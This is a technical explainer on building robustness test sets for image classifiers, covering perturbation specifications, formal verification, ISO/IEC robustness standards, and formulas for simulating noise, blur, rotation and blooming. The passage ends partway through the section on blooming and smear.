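# Building robustness test sets for deep networks with data perturbation and abstract interpretation

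## What a robustness test set is, and what a proof adds

A robustness test set is a collection of inputs for checking whether a trained neural network still gives the right answer when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. For example, a network that recognises a lorry in a photograph should still recognise it when the light fades or the camera shakes. Engineers build these sets by data perturbation, in which they take examples with known correct answers and alter them by a defined rule. They then run the network on the altered copies. Abstract interpretation instead computes with simple descriptions of whole sets of values. Because these descriptions leave out no possible value, the method can prove mathematically that no alteration within stated limits changes the answer.

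### Scores, margins and test sets

Most of this work concerns classifiers, networks that take an input such as the pixel values of an image and return one label from a fixed list. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph of simple operations. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add a constant. Others apply an activation function, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A deep network stacks these operations in many layers. Training sets the constants, which stay fixed during testing.

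The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose a digit classifier receives a handwritten 8 and gives "8" a score of 2.0, "3" a score of 1.2 and every other digit a score below 1.2. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.8. The answer is right when the margin is positive. Many networks then apply softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it can change the size of the margin but not its sign, and an evaluator can measure the margin before softmax.

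An ordinary test set consists of labelled examples that played no part in training. The network's accuracy is the share of these examples with a positive margin, so it measures performance only on unaltered inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that the network classifies as green when a single pixel is turned green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but a network could classify every unaltered photograph in a test set correctly and still make many such errors.

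The maker of a perturbed test set starts from a base input, which is an unperturbed example with its correct label, and applies a perturbation to it. A perturbation is a defined change that should leave the correct answer the same, and it has one or more parameters, such as an angle of rotation. The altered copy inherits the base input's label, so nobody has to relabel thousands of copies. But the inherited label is wrong if the perturbation changes the correct answer, as when a 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9.

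Inherited labels also make it possible to state a claim that can be proved. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi points out, so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises cats correctly. A robustness claim needs only one image with a known answer and a set of changes that do not affect that answer. The input region is the set of all inputs that a perturbation can produce from one base input within stated limits. A network has local robustness at that base input if it gives the correct answer on every input in the region or, equivalently, if the smallest margin in the region is above zero. For a region of radius ε around an input x with correct label y, Kwiatkowska and Zhang require the highest-scoring class to be y for every x′ in the region. An adversarial example is an input in the region that a search has found to break this condition.

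### How ISO/IEC groups the methods

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are standards bodies, and they sorted the available checks in a joint technical report, TR 24029-1. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) has three groups of methods:

- Statistical methods run the network on specified datasets and compute reproducible measures of its performance. ISO/IEC's sample question is how many defective units a system produces.
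- Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole domain of inputs. Here the sample question is whether the system always operates within its safety bounds.
- Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as in a field trial. An evaluator might ask whether the behaviour in a given scenario was satisfactory.

The distinction between the statistical and empirical groups is a little artificial, since both rely on observing the system run. ISO/IEC separates them because empirical results can include someone's subjective assessment, which another team may not be able to reproduce.

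Annex A covers data perturbation, with examples from images and sound, and Annex B covers the principle of abstract interpretation. Both annexes are informative, which in standards means that they explain but do not impose requirements. Abstract interpretation is a formal method, while a perturbed test set with a fixed rule and a fixed score fits best among the statistical methods. Later parts of the series follow the same division. Part 2, a full international standard from 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods, including how to measure the drop in performance on perturbed data, but ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in June 2026, with the vote closed.

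ISO/IEC does not consider any one of the groups enough to judge robustness. Each provides partial indicators, and in practice evaluators combine them. Even a very large test set is not enough by itself, though showing why takes some arithmetic.

### Why test points cannot cover a region

Handwritten digits are often stored as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 whole levels of brightness. If each of the 784 pixels can independently go down one level, stay the same, or go up one level, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. A person would not notice the difference between them. A pixel that is already fully black or fully white has only two options, but even an image made up entirely of such pixels has 2^784 variants, or about 10^236. A test set of a billion images would leave almost all of these variants untested.

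In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2019) count the images produced by a perturbation that changes far fewer pixels. They take an image of an 8 and allow its 84 brightest pixels to become brighter by any amount. If the computer stores each pixel as a 64-bit number, the resulting region contains more than 10^1154 images. Running a network on all of them is infeasible, but a single run of their abstract-interpretation tool proved that one network labels them all as an 8.

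Sampling is still useful despite these counts. Similar images usually get similar scores, so a thousand passes are some evidence about the images nobody tried. The strength of that evidence depends on how sharply the margin can fall between tested images. This can't be determined from the list of passes and failures, but it can be from the network's constants, which a proof uses. According to ISO/IEC, tested inputs are unlikely to vary enough to give any guarantee, while methods that aim at guarantees usually need approximations to cope with so many inputs and constants.

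### Proved, refuted or undecided

A program that checks local robustness can end in three ways. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the result as 1 if the program proves the property, −1 if it finds an input in the region that gets a different answer, and 0 if it does neither. A result of 0, or "undecided", reflects the limits of the program, and the network may or may not be robust in that region.

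A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it can always decide whether the property holds. An unsound method can miss a real failure and certify a network that errs. Completeness prevents false alarms, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains. A false alarm can easily arise when an incomplete method fails to find a proof and someone records this as a failure of the network. Recording the result as undecided avoids this mistake.

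In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these programs, each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A program that runs out of time or returns "unknown" gets nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct results earn. Penalizing wrong results much more heavily than undecided ones seems about right, because an engineer who reads "unknown" knows to look further, while one who is given a false proof stops looking.

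The organisers also need a rule for disagreements between programs, because nobody knows the true answer to most of the problems in advance. A program that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Anyone can check a counterexample like this with a single run. A proof can't be checked as quickly, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the program that produced it.

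PyRAT, an abstract-interpretation tool that took part in the competition, is sound according to its developers and also complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. But if a complete program reaches the time limit before finishing, it leaves the question undecided, just as an incomplete one can.

A single failed test disproves local robustness, but passing tests cannot prove it unless they cover every input in the region. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) similarly states that sampling-based methods are not sound but can search the entire input space and find counterexamples, while formal methods can be sound but incomplete. These differences are the practical reason to use both.

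### Local and global properties

Every claim so far has concerned a single base input. Part 2 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives the example of an image that a network correctly labels as a car and must still label "car" when the image is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers infinitely many angles, but only for that image. Every other image in the test set needs its own proof.

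A global property holds for all possible inputs. Evaluators can specify such properties when each input number has a meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose designers can state which values to expect in operation. This is harder for images, because individual pixels have no such meaning and it is hard to say which arrays of pixels should count as valid images.

Global robustness, in the obvious sense that no small change to any input alters the answer, is also impossible for a network that gives more than one answer. If a picture that the network labels 3 gradually fades into one that it labels 8, the label must change somewhere along the way, and at that point a tiny change to the picture alters the answer. So evaluators mostly try to prove local properties at many base inputs and report the share of inputs where the proof succeeds. What a high share implies about future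 inputs depends on how well the base inputs were chosen.

### A two-pixel example

A network small enough to work out by hand makes it possible to compare methods with the exact truth. This one has two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1, and two classes. The correct class gets the score 0.15 + ReLU(a − b), which rises as a becomes brighter than b. The other class gets the score ReLU(a + b − 1), which rises once the two pixels together exceed a brightness of 1. The margin is the difference:

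m = 0.15 + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

At the base input, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the first ReLU equals 0.2 and the second equals 0, so the unperturbed margin is 0.35 and the answer is right. If each pixel can change independently by at most e in either direction, the input region is a square with sides of length 2e, centred on the base input. How large can e become before the margin reaches zero somewhere in the square?

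Write p for the change to a and q for the change to b. Then a − b becomes 0.2 + p − q, and a + b − 1 becomes p + q. The margin can fall in two ways:

1. The first ReLU can shrink. It loses at most q − p, and it loses nothing if q − p is negative.
2. The second ReLU can grow. It gains p + q, and it gains nothing if p + q is negative.

If only one of the two amounts is positive, the margin falls by at most that amount, which cannot exceed 2e. If both are positive, the margin falls by at most (q − p) + (p + q) = 2q, which also cannot exceed 2e. So the margin is at least 0.35 − 2e everywhere in the square. It equals 0.35 − 2e when both pixels brighten by the full e, because the first ReLU stays at 0.2 and the second rises to 2e. This minimum reaches zero at e = 0.175, so the network is locally robust for every smaller e.

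The margin can also reach zero away from the worst corner. When both ReLUs are above zero, a cancels and the margin is m = 1.15 − 2b, so raising b alone from 0.4 to 0.575 brings it to zero.

Slightly beyond the limit, at e = 0.18, the four corners of the square give these margins:

| Change of 0.18 to each pixel | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| both darker | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| a brighter, b darker | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
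| a darker, b brighter | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| both brighter | 0.78 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Three corners pass comfortably and the fourth narrowly fails. The failing region covers only about 0.8% of the square, so fifty test points drawn uniformly at random would all pass about two times in three. An evaluator who saw only those fifty passes could not tell this square from one half its size in which every point is safe. The derivation above distinguishes the two squares because it uses the formula for the margin rather than a list of test results.

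Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the exact limit, here 0.175, the maximal safe radius, and describe computing it for real networks as intractable. Evaluators can instead bound it from below and above. A sound method gives a proved limit, the largest change for which it has proved local robustness at that base input, which cannot exceed 0.175 in this example. A search can find failing inputs, but none exists below 0.175. If one tool proves the network robust up to 0.12 and another finds a failure at 0.18, both results are correct, and robustness to changes between those values remains undecided until someone finds a tighter proof or a closer failure.

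## Choosing the perturbations and their limits

The two-pixel example assumed that each pixel could change by at most e. For a real network, engineers have to decide which changes to include and how strong they can be, and every later test or proof depends on those decisions. They should write them down as a specification before they make any data. Otherwise they may be tempted to set each limit just below the strength at which the network starts to fail.

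A usable specification describes the inputs the network should handle, lists each perturbation with its range, defines a correct response, and includes a reason for every limit.

### The domain of use

The domain of use is the set of inputs that developers intend the network to handle. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's robustness series requires developers to define this domain by clear attributes and recommends bounding those attributes in the specification. An attribute is any property that a person or a machine can measure or sort into categories. For a face-capture system, ISO/IEC's examples include a face that is at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% visible, and seen from no more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. For text, the possible inputs are unlimited, but developers can still bound sentence length.

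A developer can turn a bounded attribute into a perturbation by changing its value in an existing input to make a new one. The bounds on the camera angle, for example, limit the change of viewpoint to between −20 and +30 degrees.

The specification should also define which perturbations stay inside the domain. The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Its domain includes background talk, cheap microphones and technical words borrowed from English. Austrian German is outside the domain, but an evaluator may still test the recogniser on it so that users know what to expect. A failure on background talk is a defect in the product, while a failure on Austrian German mostly shows where not to use it. Changed proportions also matter. If the developers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers but 80% of actual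 speakers are men, overall accuracy can change even though each recording is of a familiar kind.

### Deriving perturbations from conditions and from failures

The draft describes two ways to find perturbations. The top-down process starts from the intended domain and breaks it into parts. For a self-driving vehicle, the environment divides into weather, lighting and road conditions, each of which divides further. The bottom-up process starts from real data, such as records of failures in the field, and groups them into previously unlisted kinds of perturbation.

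ISO/IEC recommends the top-down process at the start of a project, when there is no system yet whose failures could be studied. Developers should describe the type, variability and intensity of each challenge and justify the description, then adjust it bottom-up during development. This order makes sense because the two processes miss different things. A top-down list can include a rare condition before it causes an accident, but only if someone thinks of it. Failure records can reveal conditions nobody expected, but they leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported, so a network may misread signs without leaving a record. After deployment, ISO/IEC asks operators to keep collecting representative data and to check that the system still works in the domain for which they validated it.

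These requirements could still change before publication, although ISO/IEC closed the public enquiry on the draft on 28 April 2026.

### Stability and sensitivity

A specification must also state how the network should respond to a perturbation. Part 2 has two properties for this, stability and sensitivity, which are the extent to which the output stays the same or varies, respectively, when the input changes.

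Stability suits decisions with a fixed correct answer. For example, a traffic-sign classifier should output "50 km/h" for the same sign in full sun and under cloud. ISO/IEC allows the property to be stated as a yes-or-no question or an open one. A yes-or-no question might be whether the label stays the same for every rotation up to 5 degrees, and the open version would be how large the range of rotations can get before the label changes. A proved limit partly answers the open question. Engineers can use stability to compare networks only if the networks perform the same task on the same domain with the same objective.

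Sensitivity suits outputs that may change a little. If a second network estimates the distance to the sign, a specification could allow the estimate to change by up to half a metre when the light changes. Sometimes the output ought to change. In an example from the draft of Part 3, an evaluator adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a sentiment classifier becomes more confident that the text is positive, or that its confidence drops by no more than a set amount.

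The published note in Part 2 contradicts the official definition directly above it by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the same part described sensitivity as responding to informative changes, so the published wording looks like an editing mistake.

The two-pixel network shows how the properties differ. Its label is stable for every e below 0.175, but its margin can rise or fall by as much as 2e. If the specification also requires the margin to stay within 0.1 of its starting value, that sensitivity requirement holds only up to e = 0.05. At e = 0.1, the network always gives the right answer but fails the sensitivity requirement because its margin can move by 0.2.

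### Preserving the correct answer

A perturbed example keeps its original label, so the range of a perturbation must end before the correct answer changes. Some changes are unsafe at any strength, such as mirroring, which turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. Others, such as rotation, are safe only up to a point. On the blue "keep right" sign used in many European countries, the arrow points diagonally down to the right. Rotating the sign 45 degrees counterclockwise makes the arrow point straight to the right, which means "turn right".

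Limiting only a perturbation's strength isn't always best, because its position can determine whether the original label is still correct. A leaf over the left edge of the 8 in "80" can make a sign read "30", while a much larger leaf on the sign's border leaves the number readable. A rule that limits only the covered area would let mislabeled images into the test set.

No geometric rule shows how much blur, noise or similar change makes an image unrecognisable, so engineers can ask people. The viewers should not have seen the base input, because people who know the original will often recognise it in a picture that nobody else could read. They should also choose from the full list of classes, since a question like "Is this a 50 sign?" would reveal the answer. The engineers might then set the limit at the strongest step at which 95% of viewers choose the correct class. If 20 out of 20 viewers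 are right, that supports a true rate of only about 86% or more, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 95% takes about 59 correct answers out of 59. The limit also differs between classes. A stop sign's shape identifies it even in a very blurred picture, but speed limit signs differ from each other only in their digits.

Real conditions can be worse than this limit. Thick fog may hide a sign completely, and the system then can't fairly be expected to read "50 km/h" from the picture. The specification can instead require the system to detect these conditions and hand control to a person. ISO/IEC accepts this kind of measure as a way to achieve robustness, but evaluators then have to test how well the system detects the conditions.

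### Calibrating severity

A perturbation also needs an upper limit based on what happens in use. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define an alteration as a change that imitates a real problem in acquiring or processing an input, with a range of plausible levels. They criticise the usual focus on adversarial examples because these may not resemble anything that occurs in practice. ISO/IEC nevertheless counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of in-domain robustness. The decision to include them depends on whether someone could tamper with the input and would have a reason to.

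The choice of range can greatly affect the result. Arcaini and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the range over which accuracy stays above an acceptable minimum. If a network's accuracy is acceptable only up to a blur of 4 pixels, its robustness is 80% when the range ends at 5 pixels and 40% when it ends at 10. An engineer could raise this figure by shortening the range, so the specification needs to give a reason for each endpoint.

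Their experiments also show why a bare scale from 0 to 1 is hard to interpret. With a minimum accuracy of 80%, a classifier of handwritten digits passed on 0.1% of the blur range, while a classifier of breast-tissue images passed on about 74%. For compression, the figures were 4.6% and 100%. Both classifiers were tested at levels from 0 to 1, but a pathologist cannot tell from a blur level of 0.5 how far out of focus the microscope was. Physical units, such as milliseconds of exposure, metres of visibility or degrees of tilt, make the scale meaningful. Where no physical unit is available, the steps can be based on human judgement, for instance the blur levels at which 99%, 97% and 95% of viewers can still name the sign.

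The number of levels tested also affects the measured robustness. Arcaini and colleagues construct an accuracy curve on which ten evenly spaced levels all pass, giving a robustness of 100% when the true figure is about 50%. Testing more levels takes longer: 1,000 levels on 1,000 images take about 28 hours if each alteration takes a tenth of a second. Their method adds a level halfway between two others only where the accuracy curve could plausibly cross the minimum accuracy between them. For zoomed digits, it used 40 levels and gave a robustness of 67.6%, compared with 65.9% from 1,024 levels.

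Evaluators should keep the result at each perturbation level as well as the average. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, tests networks at seven levels of contrast, and their ranking changes between levels. The network with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a camera whose images only ever lose a little contrast.

### A specification for a daylight traffic-sign classifier

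Suppose a system finds signs in images from a car's forward camera, crops them out and passes each crop to a classifier. The domain covers the standard signs of one country, 60 cm wide, at distances of 20 to 50 metres and up to 4 metres to the side of the camera. The car travels in daylight at up to 90 km/h, and the system switches off when visibility falls below 150 metres. The specification excludes snow-covered signs and deliberate tampering. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real project would use measured ones.

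Motion blur shows how a limit can follow from the domain. Assume that the camera's focal length equals 2,000 pixels, so that an object's width in the image is 2,000 times its real width divided by its distance. A sign at 50 metres is then 24 pixels wide. Two movements blur it:

1. As the car approaches at 25 metres per second, a sign 4 metres to the side drifts outwards in the image. Its speed is 2,000 × 4 × 25 / 50², or 80 pixels per second.
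2. If vibration turns the camera at 10 degrees per second, the whole image moves at about 349 pixels per second.

In the worst case the two add up to 429 pixels per second. An exposure of 5 milliseconds, the longest that this camera uses in daylight, smears the sign over 2.1 pixels, or about 9% of its width. At 20 metres the smear is 4.2 pixels, but the sign is 60 pixels wide, so the smear is only 7% of its width. The classifier receives every crop at the same size, so the smear matters relative to the sign's width, and the distant sign sets the limit. Five severity steps can then represent exposures of 1 to 5 milliseconds, with each step adding a smear of about 1.8% of the sign's width.

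| Perturbation | Range | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | half to twice the light | The camera adjusts to the whole scene, so a shaded sign comes out too dark and a sunlit one too bright |
| Motion blur | 0 to 9% of the sign's width | The calculation above |
| Sensor noise | standard deviation of 0 to 4% of full brightness | Measured on the camera at its highest daylight amplification |
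| Fog | contrast reduced to as little as 37% | A sign at 50 metres when visibility is 150 metres |
| Tilt | −10 to +10 degrees | Bent posts and a leaning car, well short of the 45 degrees that changes an arrow's meaning |
| Partial cover | 0 to 15% of the area, away from distinguishing details | Leaves and dirt, without turning an 80 into a 30 |

The fog limit uses a common definition of visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. At one third of that distance, the remaining contrast is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37%.

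These ranges describe changes to a clear picture. If a base input is already blurred, another 9% takes it beyond the limit, so engineers should choose sharp, evenly lit photographs or subtract the blur already present. They should also have viewers check the strongest step for each class. If people cannot read speed limits at 9% blur, the range for those signs has to end earlier, even though the camera will sometimes produce worse pictures.

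The draft of Part 3 requires evaluators to test each perturbation separately where possible, and to test meaningful combinations. Six perturbations at five steps each give 30 single conditions and 375 pairs. If each perturbation can also be absent, there are 46,656 combinations, most of them of little interest. Bright sun and heavy sensor noise, for example, rarely occur together.

Knowing what causes the perturbations helps engineers choose which combinations to test. Under dark clouds the camera lengthens its exposure and amplifies the signal, so underexposure, motion blur and noise increase together. Engineers can therefore vary all three together in five steps of falling light, instead of testing all 125 combinations of five levels each. Tilt and partial cover don't depend on the weather, so they can occur at any of these steps. The viewers also need to see the combinations, because two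 changes that each leave a sign readable can make it unreadable together.

### Whether synthetic perturbations predict real failures

Even a carefully reasoned specification produces artificial fog, and researchers disagree about how well a network's performance on artificial changes predicts its performance on real ones. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included both synthetic changes and naturally different photographs. Because models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better under all conditions, the researchers measured how far each model's accuracy under a given condition exceeded what its ordinary accuracy predicted. By this measure, robustness to synthetic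 changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) reports a more favourable result on its own test set, ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Training on artificially altered images reduced the error of a standard ResNet-50 on this set from about 64% to 53%. But the same kind of training did little for other shifts, such as photographs of shopfronts from different countries. *CNS-Bench* also notes that ImageNet-R images differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as style, which makes the result hard to attribute to a single cause.

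A more direct comparison for road scenes came in 2025. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. All the networks had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at the third of five severity steps, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means no linear relationship:

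| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| mean of all 15 | all conditions | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. Their overall correlation supports a weaker claim than it may seem to, because it is based on raw scores and may partly reflect that better networks do better on everything, an effect Taori and colleagues removed. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the drop. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic scores would overestimate real performance by 20 points.

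The individual results are more useful for someone writing a specification. The low figure for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. That figure is little evidence of how well artificial darkness would work. The fog result is more worrying, because synthetic frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, correlated better with performance in real fog than synthetic fog did. So a perturbation's name, or even its appearance, is weak evidence that it affects a network as the real condition would. An unrealistic appearance does not rule a perturbation out either, because synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person but had the highest correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis in nearly the same words, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

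The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Synthetic tests seem good enough to compare networks when the synthetic condition closely matches the real one, but they are a poor way to predict a failure rate on the road. For the sign classifier, engineers could photograph a few hundred signs in real fog, record the visibility and distance, and compare the network's accuracy on the photographs with its accuracy at the matching synthetic step. If the true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 200 photographs would usually be within about 5.5 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to reveal a large mismatch. If there is one, the engineers should correct the synthetic fog before using it to build the rest of the test set.

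## Computing image perturbations

A specification may allow motion blur of up to 9% of a sign's width, but engineers must still choose how to compute the blur. Annex A of ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report lists seven kinds of image perturbation: homogeneous noising, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blurring, blooming, and smear. The traffic-sign classifier also needs tests for low contrast, partly covered signs, weather, and compression, which the annex does not include.

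A common starting point is the code for ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 synthetic corruptions at five severity levels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the set. YAMLE, a Python package for machine learning, includes an adapted copy of the code with the parameter values for each level.

In the formulas, x is a pixel's value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x′ is its value after the perturbation. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

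### Noise

NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for a robustness-testing toolkit, gives poor lighting, high sensitivity settings and overheating as causes of sensor noise. Homogeneous noise has the same distribution at every pixel, and the usual formula is:

x′ = clip(x + σn)

Here n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, separately for each pixel and colour. σ sets the strength, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For images at least 65 pixels wide, the ImageNet-C steps in YAMLE run from σ = 0.08 to σ = 0.38. The mildest step is twice the 0.04 limit in the sign specification, so engineers can't use the benchmark's scale unchanged.

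Clipping also changes the average brightness. At a black pixel, half of the random numbers are negative and become 0, so the average rises to about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.38, black areas brighten by about 39 of the 255 levels.

Real noise depends on brightness because light arrives as separate photons. If a white pixel collects c photons on average, a pixel of brightness x collects a random number P with a mean of cx, and the formula becomes x′ = clip(P/c). P follows a Poisson distribution, so the standard deviation before clipping is √(x/c). At c = 60, this is 0.09 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) and 0.03 for a dark one (x = 0.05). The dark pixel's standard deviation is smaller, but it is 58% of the pixel's brightness, compared with 18% for the mid-grey pixel. At the strongest ImageNet-C step, c is only 3, so each colour channel can take only four values.

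*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo et al., 2022) combines photon noise with normally distributed electronic noise. This still differs from the noise in a finished photograph, because cameras fill in missing colours and smooth the picture before saving it, which spreads noise across neighbouring pixels. Engineers can check for this difference by photographing a plain grey card with the real camera and comparing the noise in the photograph with the simulated noise.

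### Brightness and contrast

The simplest way to brighten an image is to add a constant to every pixel. Adding 40 to a pixel of 230 gives 270, which clips to 255. A neighbouring pixel of 220 also becomes 255, so the edge between them disappears. Subtracting 40 afterwards doesn't restore the edge, because both pixels become 215.

Adding a constant also imitates exposure poorly. Doubling the exposure doubles the light, but image files store light on a curve that gives more levels to dark tones. To imitate exposure, a program should convert the stored values to amounts of light, multiply those by a factor k, and convert back. With sRGB, the most common encoding, a stored value of 100 becomes about 138 when the light doubles and about 71 when it halves. Doubling the stored value to 200 would multiply the light by about 4.5, which is outside the specification's range of half to twice.

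ImageNet-C brightens images by adding between 0.1 and 0.5 to the largest of a pixel's three colour values and scaling the other two in proportion. For example, adding 0.2 this way changes a dark red of (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.15, 0.15). Adding 0.2 to all three values would give (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), a greyer red. This difference matters for signs because their colours carry meaning.

Darkening a photograph turns pure white areas a flat grey, because the photograph has no detail there. A darkened daylight photograph also lacks the noise of one taken in low light, so Kar and colleagues reduce the brightness and then add noise.

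Lower contrast, as in flat light, brings every pixel closer to the image's mean m:

x′ = m + c(x − m)

In ImageNet-C, the factor c ranges from 0.4 to 0.05. At c = 0.4 and a mean of 0.5, a pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.62. But the mean depends on the whole image, so if a program reduces contrast before cropping the image to the sign, a dark road might lower the mean to 0.3, and the same pixel would become 0.5.

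At c = 0.05, rounding to whole numbers when saving to a file reduces the 256 levels to about 13. If the network receives the unrounded values from memory, it has all the original detail, and the test could be much easier.

### Blur and vibration

Most blurs use convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a grid of weights called the kernel. In one dimension, the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The weights add up to 1, so the blur spreads the brightness without changing the total.

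The shape of the kernel depends on what causes the blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads a point into a disc, whose radius is the parameter. A moving camera spreads it along a line. *RoboDepth* (2023), which studies how networks estimate distance in corrupted images, describes a kernel set by the direction and speed of the movement. For the sign 24 pixels wide at 50 metres, the limit was a smear of 2.1 pixels. If the movement is horizontal, the kernel covers one whole pixel and 0.55 of a pixel on either side. Dividing these widths by 2.1 gives weights of about 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26.

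These weights are correct only at the original size. If the program enlarges the sign to 48 pixels before blurring it, the smear must be 4.2 pixels long, and the old kernel would produce half the intended blur.

Vibration needs a different kernel if the camera swings back and forth several times during one exposure. The camera slows near each turning point, so it spends two thirds of the time in the outer half of its range. The weights should therefore be largest at the ends, rather than in the middle as in a bell-shaped kernel. This can produce a double image. Slower vibration mostly shifts the whole image from one frame to the next. NRTK's vibration function has separate horizontal and vertical amplitudes.

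Blurring a finished photograph also makes lamps too dim. A headlight may be a hundred times brighter than a white wall, but the file stores 255 for both. Spreading that 255 over ten pixels leaves only about 25 in each, whereas the real headlight would leave a white streak.

Engineers should test blur code on a single white pixel before relying on it. For example, YAMLE's rewritten motion blur places the weights of its "horizontal" kernel in a column and rotates the kernel by up to 45 degrees either way, so the smears run closer to vertical than horizontal. The snow function uses the same code with an extra 90-degree rotation, so its flakes streak sideways.

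### Rotation and atmospheric turbulence

A rotation by an angle θ moves the point (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

Rotating the pixel at (10, 0) by 5 degrees moves it to about (9.96, 0.87), which lies between pixels. Programs usually find the point in the old image that corresponds to each new pixel and estimate its value by interpolation. For a source point at (9.96, 0.87), bilinear interpolation takes 84% of the value from pixel (10, 1), 12% from (10, 0), 3% from (9, 1) and 1% from (9, 0). This blurs the image slightly, so a rotation test measures resistance to tilt and slight blur combined.

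Rotation also leaves empty corners. Many programs fill them with black, which could cause network errors that a real tilted camera would not. If the engineers rotate the full photograph before cropping out the sign, real background fills the corners. This formula only covers rotation in the plane of the image, so a sign seen from the side needs a perspective transformation.

Atmospheric turbulence bends an image unevenly, because air at different temperatures refracts light by different amounts. A program can imitate it by giving each pixel its own small displacement:

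x′(u, v) = x(u + a(u, v), v + b(u, v))

The displacements a and b have to vary smoothly. One method draws random numbers for all pixels, blurs them and multiplies the result by a strength factor. The width of the blur determines whether the distortion looks like broad waves or fine ripples.

ImageNet-C's elastic transformation does this and also stretches and shifts the whole image at random. Its severity steps vary the kind of distortion as well as the amount. On an image 224 pixels wide, the code moves the reference points for the stretch by up to 45 pixels at step 2 but only 4.5 pixels at step 3, where finer ripples become the main distortion. Better performance at step 3 than at step 2 therefore does not show that a network tolerates stronger distortion.

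The parameters of NRTK's turbulence function include altitude and exposure time. A short exposure captures the ripples that turbulence causes, while a long one averages them into blur. Turbulence is probably too weak to justify a test over the 20 to 50 metres in the sign specification, but it can matter for a camera that records objects kilometres away.

### Blooming and smear

Both effects come from strong light on a CCD, an image sensor that collects charge in each pixel and moves it along columns to read it out. Blooming occurs when a pixel receives more charge than it can hold and the excess spills into its neighbours. A simple algorithm caps each pixel at 1, passes half of the excess to the pixel above and half to the one below, and repeats until no pixel exceeds 1. A column with light values 0.2, 0.2, 2, 0.2, 0.2 becomes 0.2, 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0.2.

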